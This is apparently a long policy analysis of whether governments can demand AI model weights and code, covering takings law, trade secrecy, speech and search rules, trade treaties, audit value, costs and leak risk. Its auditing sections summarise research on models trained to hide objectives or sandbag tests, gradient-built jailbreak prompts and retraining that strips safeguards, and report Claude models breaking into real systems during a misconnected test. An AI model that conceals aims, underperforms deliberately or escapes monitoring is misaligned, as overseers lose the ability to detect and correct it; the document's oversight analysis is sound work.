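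Models trained before the law took effect are a harder case. Monsanto's rights depended on the law in force when it submitted its data, so the government could argue that a developer depositing an old model does so knowing the terms. The developer would reply that it spent its money on the model before those terms were announced. This reply would be stronger if the developer had to deposit the model even after withdrawing it from sale. Applying the duty only to models released after a fixed date would avoid most of this dispute.

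A later case makes even advance notice less reliable. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a programme that required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government. The government cited the Monsanto decision, but the court held that selling raisins was not a special benefit for which the government could demand property in return. Monsanto's case had concerned dangerous pesticides and information about their dangers. A developer would argue that selling a model is like selling raisins, while a regulator would compare the model to a pesticide. The regulator's comparison is fairly good for a model that can hack into banks, but it supports a demand for safety evidence much better than a demand to run the model for the agency's own purposes.

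### Sealed copies and published secrets

A sealed deposit takes much less from a developer than publication does. Musser found only one case in which a court struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients. One judge in the majority thought publication completely destroyed the companies' property in their trade secrets. The other applied the usual test for regulations, under which courts consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

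Under that test, a confidential deposit seems fairly unlikely to count as a taking, because the developer can still sell the model and exclude every competitor. A developer might argue that a compulsory copy is more like a seizure, since *Horne* treated the physical appropriation of raisins as a taking regardless of the economic loss. But unlike the growers, who lost their raisins, the developer would still have its weights. No court has yet decided whether a compulsory copy should be treated like a physical seizure.

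A current case challenges a much milder demand, California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law took its trade secrets and compelled it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law and criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as reported in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator*.

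xAI appealed. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by a group that supports the law, stresses that it does not require companies to publish weights or source code. A developer resisting a demand for its weights would have no trouble showing that a real secret was at stake, so a loss for xAI would not settle that developer's case.

Even a successful takings claim may not stop the federal government. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned an order blocking the EPA because Monsanto could seek compensation afterwards. For federal schemes, the Fifth Amendment therefore usually requires the government to pay for access rather than preventing it. State schemes are more vulnerable to legal challenge. According to Musser, the Massachusetts law was struck down because it gave the tobacco companies no way to claim compensation. Musser also notes that governments do not always have to pay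 for property they take in an emergency, and that states have more freedom when they regulate to protect public health.

### How pesticide makers share test data

US pesticide law has a form of compulsory licence for secret data. As the U.S. Supreme Court described the law in 1984, a company with a new active ingredient gets exclusive use of its data for ten years. After that, until the fifteenth year, a competitor can rely on the data if it offers to pay. If the companies can't agree on a price, arbitrators set it, and a court can review their decision only for fraud or misrepresentation. A data owner that refuses to take part loses its claim to payment. After fifteen years, the EPA can use the data for anybody's application without charge.

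Monsanto argued that this took its property for its competitors' private benefit. The court answered that Congress had a public purpose, which was to avoid duplicate research and bring new products to buyers sooner. A law that made developers license their AI weights to competitors for payment could probably pass the same test.

However, the EPA can consult the pesticide data it already holds when it reviews a competitor's application, so the competitor doesn't need to receive the original company's files. The closest equivalent in AI would be a regulator that lets one company rely on another's safety tests. For example, a hospital supplier that adapts a licensed model might pay to rely on the original developer's test results, without receiving anything that would help it copy the model.

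The exclusivity periods would also have to be much shorter, because frontier models go out of date quickly. The trial court in Monsanto's case found that developing a pesticide could take 14 to 22 years, so ten years of exclusivity was not especially long. The Supreme Court noted that Monsanto had kept expanding its research after the 1978 changes, which is modest evidence that a company can tolerate compulsory sharing. But Monsanto had to share only test data, and a competitor still needed to make the pesticide.

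In an early arbitration case, arbitrators gave Stauffer Chemical half of its testing costs plus a royalty on the sales of its competitor PPG. In a law review article written after the Monsanto decision, Boyd found that the law's competing goals had often left original data owners inadequately protected.

### Putting a price on weights

The methods for valuing a trade secret can give very different results. Consider a developer with a six-month-old model. Every figure here is hypothetical:

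- The developer spent $1 billion on the model, but could build an equivalent now for $400 million.
- It expects $2 billion in further sales before the model becomes obsolete, half of which would be profit.
- A government agency would have bought $80 million of service. If it receives the weights, it buys none.
- A licensed competitor would take $600 million of the developer's sales, at the same 50 percent profit margin before any royalty.
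- Publishing the weights would cost the developer 80 percent of its remaining sales.
- The royalty is 20 percent of the value of the licensed service.

| Method | Sealed deposit | Agency runs the model | Competitor sells the model | Weights become public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost | $400 million | $400 million | $400 million | $400 million |
| Lost profit | $0 | $40 million | $300 million | $800 million |
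| Reasonable royalty | $0 | $16 million | $120 million | No licensee to charge |

Replacement cost is the same in every column because it is the price of rebuilding the model, regardless of how much the developer loses. It would be a sensible measure if the government took the only copy. But under this measure the government would pay $400 million for a sealed deposit even though the developer still has the model, and would cover only half the developer's loss if the model were published. The developer might ask for the $1 billion it originally spent, but a buyer wouldn't normally pay that for a model it could rebuild for less.

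Lost profit measures the harm much more closely. It also fits the U.S. Supreme Court's standard best, because the court said compensation should cover the loss in the data's market value. But it depends on a forecast. A developer has a strong incentive to predict very high sales, and the government can reply that another company's next model would have taken most of them anyway.

A reasonable royalty is what a willing owner and a willing user would have agreed to. At a 20 percent royalty, the competitor pays $120 million for a licence that costs the developer $300 million, so no sensible developer would have accepted. The competitor's profit before royalties is also $300 million, so it would lose money if it paid more than that. When a competitor only takes the developer's existing customers, therefore, no royalty would benefit both sides.

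A royalty is a better measure of compensation than lost profit when the licensee serves customers whom the developer doesn't. If an agency runs the model on an isolated military network that the developer refuses to supply, the developer loses no sales, so compensation for lost profit would be zero. A royalty would still pay the developer for the use.

Because these differences are so large, a statute should set the method for calculating compensation in advance. Otherwise the government could take a frontier model without knowing whether it owed $16 million or $400 million. The statute could require the government to pay only the cost of preparing a sealed deposit at first, then pay more if an agency runs the model or a competitor receives it.

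### Keeping a deposit secret

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, but its fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information counts as confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Weights deposited under a promise of secrecy would easily fit that description. A separate exemption covers properly classified material.

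FOIA's exemptions let an agency withhold a record but don't forbid the agency from releasing it. The Trade Secrets Act largely fills that gap. A federal employee who discloses a trade secret without legal authority can be fired, fined and imprisoned for up to a year. The Act applies to official agency decisions to release information as well as to leaks. Under a long-standing executive order, agencies must also generally warn companies before releasing their confidential information, which gives a developer time to sue.

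The Trade Secrets Act has two weaknesses as protection for deposited AI models. It punishes disclosure, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that it gives no assurance against internal use, so an agency that ran a deposited model for its own work might not violate it. The Act also mainly covers federal employees, while an AI scheme might depend heavily on outside experts. An AI law could copy the separate criminal penalty in pesticide law, which covers contractors.

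Federal law separately punishes trade-secret theft with up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. These penalties may discourage theft, but they can't make stolen weights secret again.

Giving a trade secret to the government doesn't normally end its legal protection if the government must keep it confidential. Without that duty, the developer risks losing that protection, because, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained, an owner loses its property right by disclosing a secret to people who have no obligation to protect it. A deposit law should therefore require everyone who handles the weights to keep them confidential, and state that depositing them doesn't affect their trade secret status. Developers should still mark the files as secret and record who receives them.

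Other countries' rules can be weaker. Britain's Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets, but officials must normally weigh that exemption against the public interest in disclosure. A separate exemption for information supplied in confidence by others is stronger. An international custodian would need to know which country's law applied before it accepted a deposit.

### Whether weights are speech

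American courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects model weights. The nearest precedent comes from the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a government licence to export his encryption program. A district court held that source code was speech. The appeals court agreed, but did not extend this to object code, the form a machine runs. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, note that the decision isn't binding and conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

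*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) similarly distinguishes source code, which programmers use to express ideas to one another, from weights, which are mainly instructions to a machine.

*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) argues that companies make protected editorial choices when they select training data, set a model's aims and design its safeguards. Barthold relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated some decisions by social media companies about what to display as expression. One Lawfare article goes further and calls language models "pure speech", which would require courts to review regulation very strictly. Another Lawfare article, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, replies that a chatbot can give an opinion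 that nobody at its developer holds, so its answers are hard to describe as one person communicating with another. The article accepts that model weights may still have some First Amendment protection.

Even if Barthold is right about training choices, some demands for weights could still be constitutional. The First Amendment protects a newspaper's editorial choices, but the newspaper must still show its accounts to tax inspectors. Most of the debate concerns laws that stop people from releasing weights or models, whereas a confidential deposit leaves a developer free to say and publish what it likes.

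The risk grows if the same law controls publication. Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept a release-approval system with proper procedures. They expect a law that classified AI research to face much more trouble, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Vagle recommends building First Amendment safeguards into any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. That seems prudent, since fast court review would help developers either way.

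Compelled disclosure can raise speech problems even when it is confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities privately report their major donors to the state. The rule collected far more than the state needed and could discourage people from donating. The state had also mistakenly posted nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms online. A deposit that included users' conversations could raise a similar objection, because people might stop asking a chatbot about politics or religion. Weights and source code contain much less information about individual users, although weights can contain some personal data from training.

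### Warrants and review by a judge

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. They can get one by showing that they chose the business under a neutral inspection plan, even if they don't suspect a crime. A regulator could therefore use a similar plan for routine visits to AI developers.

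A demand for records usually doesn't need a warrant, but the company must have a chance to object. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected a law that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotel owners could not ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before they faced punishment for refusing. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill looks vulnerable to the same objection because it imposes heavy daily fines and provides no procedure for contesting a request.

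Inspectors can sometimes search businesses in closely regulated industries without a warrant. The court in *Patel* said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. AI is unlikely to join them soon, because companies have built it mostly without the detailed, long-standing supervision that those businesses expect. A licensing system that lasted for decades might change that.

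A subpoena with a right to object is the safest route for a regulator. Judges generally enforce an agency's subpoena if the request is within its powers, reasonably specific and relevant. The CFTC wanted to avoid this procedure when it sought trading firms' source code. A quick ruling, like the one suggested for escrow disputes, would work here too if the developer had to preserve the exact model in the meantime. In a real emergency, officials may not need to wait for a judge.

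### Source code in trade agreements

Trade agreements mainly affect governments that want access to foreign companies' technology. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since 2020, has one of the strictest source-code clauses. According to the text in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), Article 19.16 forbids a government from requiring access to source code, or to an algorithm "expressed in that source code", as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using software. The article protects only software owned by a person from another member country, so it doesn't stop the United States from demanding an American developer's code.

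The article makes an exception for regulators and courts, which can order a company to preserve source code and make it available for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. A footnote says that such disclosure doesn't harm the code's status as a trade secret. If an American model caused an accident in Toronto, a Canadian regulator could demand the relevant code. Canada would have much more difficulty defending a law that made every American developer deposit its code before selling there, because the deposit would not be for a specific investigation or inspection.

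The chapter also excludes government procurement, so a Canadian hospital agency could require source-code escrow in its own contract, just as Virginia's agencies can. ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), from a technology think tank, lists this exclusion among the chapter's flaws. Removing the exclusion could make it harder for public customers to require ordinary escrow.

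The *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* (2026), from the trade association ICPA, confirms that neither Article 19.16 nor the rest of the chapter mentions model weights. Vague wording can prevent a regulator from reaching the weights under domestic law, but it may help regulators when it appears in a treaty that restricts them. Canada could argue that the article doesn't cover an order for weights, at least if the order doesn't also require source code. The developer would answer that this reading defeats the article's purpose, because the weights are worth more than the code.

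The Trans-Pacific agreement, now called the CPTPP, has a narrower clause. Article 14.17 covers only mass-market software, excludes software used for critical infrastructure, and doesn't mention algorithms. *TPP Article 14.17 & Free Software* (Intellectual Property Watch, 2015) reproduces the text. The agreement's members include Japan, Canada, Australia and Britain, but not the United States, which withdrew from the original agreement in 2017.

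The CPTPP clause also allows source-code terms in commercial contracts, orders to modify code to comply with the law, and disclosure in patent disputes. But it lacks the USMCA's explicit exception for investigations, so a regulator would have to rely on the CPTPP's general exceptions. Both agreements have broad exceptions for essential security, which would probably cover a military demand for a model.

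The CPTPP's source-code clause protects only owners from member countries, so an American developer gets less protection than a Canadian one. An American company might qualify if a subsidiary in a member country owned the software. The clause also covers only "mass-market" software, and it is unclear whether that includes a frontier model. A public chatbot with millions of users probably qualifies, but a special version for banks probably doesn't.

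### The US reversal and the position in 2026

The United States promoted source-code clauses for years, but in October 2023 Katherine Tai, President Biden's trade representative, withdrew American support for proposed World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on source code and cross-border data. Her office said that Congress needed room to decide how to regulate large technology companies. The text negotiators published in July 2024 had no source-code clause, and the United States didn't endorse it. ICPA reports that 67 WTO members adopted an interim path towards an e-commerce agreement in 2026.

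This reversal didn't change the USMCA. On July 1, 2026, the United States declined to extend that agreement in its current form, which triggered annual reviews through 2036 but left the digital trade chapter binding. As of October 18, ICPA had found no formal proposal on AI source code or weights from any of the three governments, and no completed dispute ruling under the chapter. ICPA expected the Trump administration to favour keeping strong protection for source code. According to a UK government policy paper, CPTPP ministers have decided to renegotiate that agreement's e-commerce chapter and told officials to begin in early 2026.

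Industry groups mostly want to keep the USMCA clause. ITIF argues that it protects intellectual property from forced disclosure, and companies have good reason to worry about this after their experience in China and Russia. The clause also helps smaller software companies, which can't refuse a government's demand as easily as Apple can.

Critics think it protects too much. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *CUSMA 2026* (CUSMA is Canada's name for the agreement) warns that this protection could impede AI regulation and efforts to address the effects of social media algorithms on children. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Negotiations* argues that the wider digital chapter threatens competition and consumer safety.

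The critics' case is strongest for routine checks, because an auditor may need to examine a system before anyone knows that something is wrong, and a developer could argue that such a check isn't a "specific" inspection. It is weaker for investigations after an accident, which the exception clearly allows. Governments could settle much of the disagreement by stating that scheduled safety inspections count as specific, while keeping the ban on demanding code merely as a condition of entering a market.

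## What code and weights add to oversight

A regulator should know what it would learn from code and weights before it takes on these legal difficulties. Outside testing alone can reveal a lot. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of Volkswagen diesels on the road and found far more pollution than the cars produced in laboratory tests, without ever seeing the cheating software. Compelled access is worth the trouble if it lets the regulator find problems that outside tests miss, or explain the ones they reveal.

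### Source code is neither necessary nor sufficient

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a computer makes decisions fairly. They were writing about programs that count votes, approve loans, choose taxpayers for audit or grant visas.

Disclosing code may not be enough, because people can read it and miss its flaws. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw that entered the security program OpenSSL in 2011. Hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on the program and anyone could read its code, yet nobody reported the flaw until 2014. A reader also can't be sure that the disclosed program is the one that made the decisions. If the program learned its decision rule from data, the code may not contain that rule.

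Disclosure may not be necessary because cryptography can prove some things about a secret program. Suppose a government wants to show that it treats all visa applicants alike:

1. Before it sees any applications, it fixes its decision rule and publishes a cryptographic commitment. This works like a sealed envelope, since it hides the rule but prevents anyone from changing it later.
2. With each decision, it publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed rule, applied to that person's file, gave the announced result.
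3. If someone challenges the rule itself, a court can have the envelope opened and read what is inside.

The first two steps show that the government applied one rule to everybody, but not that the rule was lawful or sensible. Somebody with authority still has to read the rule in the third step, and escrow provides similar access. The argument is therefore a much stronger objection to publishing code as a cure for unfairness than to letting an official inspect it in confidence. Proofs of this kind also still take a lot of computation for large neural networks.

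### The hidden function in New York's DNA software

New York City's DNA software is a good test of the argument because officials kept the code secret for years before a judge ordered them to hand it over. The city's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to estimate how likely it was that a suspect's DNA was in a mixture of several people's DNA. ProPublica reported that the office used FST in about 1,350 criminal cases from 2011 until it phased the program out in 2017, and that it successfully opposed defence lawyers' requests to examine the code.

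In July 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ruled in *U.S. v. Johnson* that the code was relevant, at least for a hearing on whether the expert evidence was admissible. She let the defence see it under an order that barred the parties from sharing it. Nathaniel Adams, the defence's expert, then found a function that discarded data in certain circumstances. According to *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System*, the function conflicted with the method the laboratory had described in testimony, at conferences and in peer-reviewed publications. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*, Caproni lifted her order in 2017 at ProPublica's request. ProPublica then published the code.

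Researchers later ran 439 of the laboratory's own validation samples and found that 104 triggered the function, which tended to make people whose DNA was absent from a sample look more like contributors.

Since the function affected nearly a quarter of those samples, an outsider could probably have detected it without the code, by writing a second program that followed the published method and comparing its results with FST's on the same samples. But this would have required a working copy of FST, which the defence didn't have, and would have shown only that the two programs disagreed, whereas code review identified the cause. So Kroll and colleagues are right that code isn't strictly necessary, but the alternative also needed the laboratory's cooperation.

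Adams could compare FST's code with a published method, which made it easier to review. Nobody has written down how a frontier model should arrive at each answer. Source code review is more promising for the ordinary software around the model. If a developer's serving code turned off a safety filter for certain customers, an inspector could find the line that did it, much as Adams found the function in FST. Examining the weights would not reveal the change.

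### The case against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the main argument for deeper access to the model itself. It points out that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so good answers during testing can't rule out that the model will behave badly when an input contains a particular trigger phrase.

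An auditor with the weights has better ways to search for prompts that produce forbidden answers. A computer can calculate how small changes to a prompt would push the model towards such an answer, keep the most promising change and repeat. Some of the resulting prompts look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them.

The auditor can also retrain the model. Training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo the safety measures in a large language model, so retraining gives a regulator a fair idea of what a thief could do with stolen weights. A test of the public service mostly measures how well the model refuses harmful requests.

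A third possibility is to examine the model's internal activity. Casper and colleagues take the example of an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to users' politics. Sending it messages from imaginary conservatives and liberals can reveal pandering but can't prove its absence. Showing that nothing in the model's internal activity distinguishes the two groups would be much better evidence that it doesn't pander. Casper and colleagues concede that analyzing large models this thoroughly is still an open challenge.

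There is also a case for giving auditors code, data and documents. An auditor who has the developer's code can start retraining a model much sooner, because the developer may have spent weeks or months finding the right settings. Training data can help trace a behaviour to its source, and records of internal tests show what the developer has already tried.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, not as a substitute for everything else. Black-box testing shows how the system behaves in use, works for any kind of model, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. Casper and colleagues slightly weaken their own case for white-box access by noting that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who designed them on open models and then tried them on the closed ones. An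 auditor can therefore sometimes get part of the benefit of white-box access without the secret weights.

Some limits on oversight have little to do with access to code or weights. Before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested it through an API on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities because it had too few tasks that were hard enough, and access to the weights would not have supplied more. A small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic did help, by supporting METR's view that Mythos 5 was roughly in line with the existing trend.

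| Access | What a regulator can learn | What it would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | How the live system answers the prompts it tries | What other prompts would produce, and why |
| Source code | Hand-written rules, filters and training methods | What the model learned |
| Weights | The effect of computer-designed attacks and retraining; some internal concepts | How the developer uses and supervises the model |
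| Training data | Possible sources of a behaviour | Whether the model picked it up |
| Operating records | What the model did in real use, and whether monitors noticed | Anything the developer didn't log |
| Staff | The reasons for decisions, and where to look next | What staff don't know or won't say |

### Experiments with planted flaws

Researchers can measure the value of access by planting a flaw in a model and asking other people to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They first gave a model the secret aim of pleasing reward models, the automatic graders that score answers during training. They used invented research documents to teach the model that these graders had odd preferences, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to cater to such preferences and to hide that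 it was doing so.

Four teams, who knew nothing about the aim, then had three days to look for worrying behaviour and its cause. Three teams could use the weights and the training data, and all three found the aim. Their methods included searching the training data and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into more recognisable concepts. The fourth team, which had only API access and no training data, did not find it.

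This is striking evidence for deeper access, but the comparison group was only one team, which may have been less lucky. The experiment also can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data. The data contained the invented documents, which gave any team that searched it well an unusually good clue. A real developer's data might contain nothing so explicit.

A follow-up by the same researchers, who by then knew the model's secret, further complicates the result. They got revealing text by making the model write the user's side of a conversation, which worked because it had learned to conceal the secret only when speaking as the assistant. This method doesn't require the weights, but it does require more control over the prompt than commercial APIs usually give.

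Later experiments have been less favourable to white-box methods. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. A second team could not reliably identify which ones. Black-box methods failed because the deceptive models imitated a weaker model convincingly. Probes, simple classifiers that look for a pattern in a model's internal activity, were more promising, but other behaviours the first team had planted could distort their results.

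After retraining on a single correct example of the task, the deceptive models consistently showed their full ability. Honest models sometimes improved too, so improvement alone didn't prove deception. Being able to retrain a model would therefore help a regulator a lot in finding out what the model can do, but less in proving that it was deceptive.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. For instance, a model would write replies suited to a female user but deny knowing the user's sex. In most settings, the most effective way to uncover the secret was a black-box method called prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue.

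*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, made a larger comparison using 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent audited the models with different sets of tools. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools that generated many varied prompts. Some tools that worked well by themselves helped the agent little, apparently because it couldn't make good use of their output. A skilled person might have done better with the same tools.

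All these experiments used planted flaws in models much weaker than today's best, and natural flaws may be harder or easier to find. Still, the results suggest that a regulator should value being able to retrain a model and access its training data more than being able to read its internal activity with current tools. They also suggest that an API that allows prefilling and turns off the filters could provide some of the benefits of fuller access at a much lower risk.

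### What METR needed besides weights

The experiments test whether a model has a hidden flaw. A regulator also has to judge whether the company running the model would notice and contain it, and METR's work at Anthropic shows what kind of evidence that requires.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low. It made claims about the models themselves, such as that they are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and also claimed that monitoring and restrictions would probably stop much of the harm from a model that misbehaved. White-box access could help check the claims about the models, but it would do very little to check the claim about monitoring and restrictions, which depends on Anthropic's computers, settings and staff.

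Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of METR, reviewed the report's section on misalignment, where models pursue aims their developer didn't intend. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had no access to the weights, but a few pages of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

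Operating records were just as important after several Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but the test environment was mistakenly connected to the real internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic says it first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling material for METR, staff came across transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident.

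Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed without finding another case as serious. Nobody could have discovered the faulty connection by studying the weights. The fourth incident came to light because outsiders were about to look.

Other METR reviews drew on more than a written report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For a review in March 2026, Anthropic gave METR (2026) passages missing from the public report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) said deeper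 access had let it put limits on the risk without some of its earlier caveats. It favoured periodic reviews of a whole company.

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave a METR team what *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

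The first results appeared on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. But it thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR based this partly on extensive private data.

Readers can't check much of that reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and say that the redactions mattered. A public regulator with its own legal right to the evidence could at least show it to a court or a legislative committee in private.

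Even with full access, people could disagree about what the evidence shows. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. That is a good reason to be modest about what a deposit would prove, though it is hard to see how anyone would develop better standards without more access.

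### What it takes to use a deposit

A public body that received the trillion-weight model described earlier, with its code and documentation, could run ordinary tests on one eight-chip server. Retraining all the weights would take far more memory, because the computer must keep about 16 bytes for each weight instead of two. That comes to 16 terabytes, the memory of 56 chips, before counting any working memory. Other methods train only a small add-on to the model and need much less memory. The costs below assume a rental price of $5 per chip-hour.

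| Task | Chips | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary testing | 8 | About $29,000 |
| Recording internal activity or training a small add-on | 16 | About $58,000 |
| Retraining all the weights | 80 | About $288,000 |

These sums are small for a national government, and the computing time is manageable too. A server producing 2,000 tokens a second would finish 1,000 tasks of a million tokens each in just under six days. A regulator that needed results sooner could rent more servers, if it could find secure ones with the right chips.

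Staff would be harder to find than chips, because many of the people needed could earn far more at the companies they would be inspecting. A reasonable team for one developer might have six engineers to run the model, six people to design and carry out tests, five to retrain it and study its internals, four to examine logs and monitoring, two security specialists and two lawyers. At an assumed $400,000 each, including overheads, those 25 people would cost $10 million a year, nearly three times as much as renting 80 chips for a year. The Huawei centre had 38 staff and worked on products that changed more slowly than AI models.

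Expertise matters as much as numbers. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, made this point about METR's new access and added that evaluators also need tests they can repeat. Anthropic lists expertise and independence among the things evaluators need, and thinks they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. A public body could achieve independence more easily than expertise.

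The team would also need AI to help read the records. At five minutes each, the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's scan flagged would take one person more than 400 working years to read. A regulator might have to use the developer's own model, as Anthropic did, and would then want another company's model to check a sample.

Keeping up with new models is probably the hardest part of oversight. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's report came out 14 and 16 weeks after July 15, the date of the models they assessed. Anthropic spent some of that time writing, but a frontier model can lose much of its lead over the same period. A deposit before release would give inspectors a head start. It could still come too late, because internal use begins before release, and Anthropic's risk report treats catastrophic harm from internal use as more likely than from outside customers' use. A deposit law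 aimed at this risk would have to cover internal models and require reports on how the company was using them.

A smaller agency could reasonably do without the deposit at first. For the same money, it could put a few specialists inside each company, where the model already runs and they can easily consult the logs and engineers. A deposit is more useful when the developer has failed, refuses to cooperate or might have changed the evidence.

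### Finding a problem and being able to act on it

Access helps a regulator find problems but doesn't give it the power to fix them. After road tests raised suspicions about its cars' emissions, Volkswagen spent more than a year offering explanations other than cheating. It admitted the cheating in September 2015, only after regulators had threatened to withhold the approval it needed to sell its 2016 diesels.

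In the DNA case, Adams's discovery gave defence lawyers new arguments, but it didn't automatically reopen earlier cases. METR can publish its opinion that Anthropic may have crossed a warning threshold, but it can't make the company act, because Anthropic set the threshold and decides what should follow.

Of the American bills, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the Department of Energy collect a complete model but not stop its release, while the MONITOR Act would let the government withhold approval without collecting the weights. The power to withhold approval looks more useful for preventing harm. California's secretary of state had the power both to review the code of the state's voting machines and to withhold approval of them.

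What a regulator can do also depends on the kind of evidence it has. A judge can easily understand a transcript in which a model helps plan an attack, and the developer can try to reproduce it. A probe result that suggests deception is much easier to dispute, especially while experiments show that such probes can be wrong. A regulator would therefore often use white-box methods to find a suspicious case, then look for an ordinary prompt that demonstrates it. If a model behaves badly only in rare conditions, the regulator may not find such a prompt in time. A legislature would have to decide in advance whether a regulator could delay a release based only on evidence from inside the model, and for how long.

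## Leakage and misuse once a government holds a copy

A regulator that holds a model's weights can study them in ways that outside testing doesn't allow. But the regulator's copy is one more that thieves could steal, and other parts of the government may want to use it. Locks and guards help prevent theft, but they do little to prevent misuse by officials who are allowed to access the weights.

### How a second copy changes the odds

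Suppose n organisations each hold a copy of the same model, and let p1, p2, ..., pn be the probabilities that thieves take each copy within a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that every copy stays safe that year is (1 − p1)(1 − p2)...(1 − pn), and the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)...(1 − pn).

Suppose a developer has a 5% annual risk of a leak and a government custodian has a 3% risk. If the risks are independent, the combined annual risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97, or 7.85%. The custodian's copy therefore raises the total risk by more than half, even though the custodian is safer than the developer. Over three years, the copy raises the risk from 14.3% to 21.7%. Nobody has enough data to estimate the real probabilities, so the calculation is mainly useful for showing how the result changes with the assumptions.

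| Hypothetical arrangement | Chance of a leak within a year |
|---|---|
| Developer's copy only (5%) | 5% |
| Government copy added (3%), independent risks | 7.85% |
| As above, but one shared flaw accounts for a 2% risk at both sites | 5.97% |
| Government copy (3%), with a data link that raises the developer's risk to 6% | 8.82% |
| Government copy kept sealed and offline (0.5%) | 5.5% |
| Government copy (3%), with state help that cuts the developer's risk to 2% | 4.94% |
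| The same state help, but no government copy | 2% |

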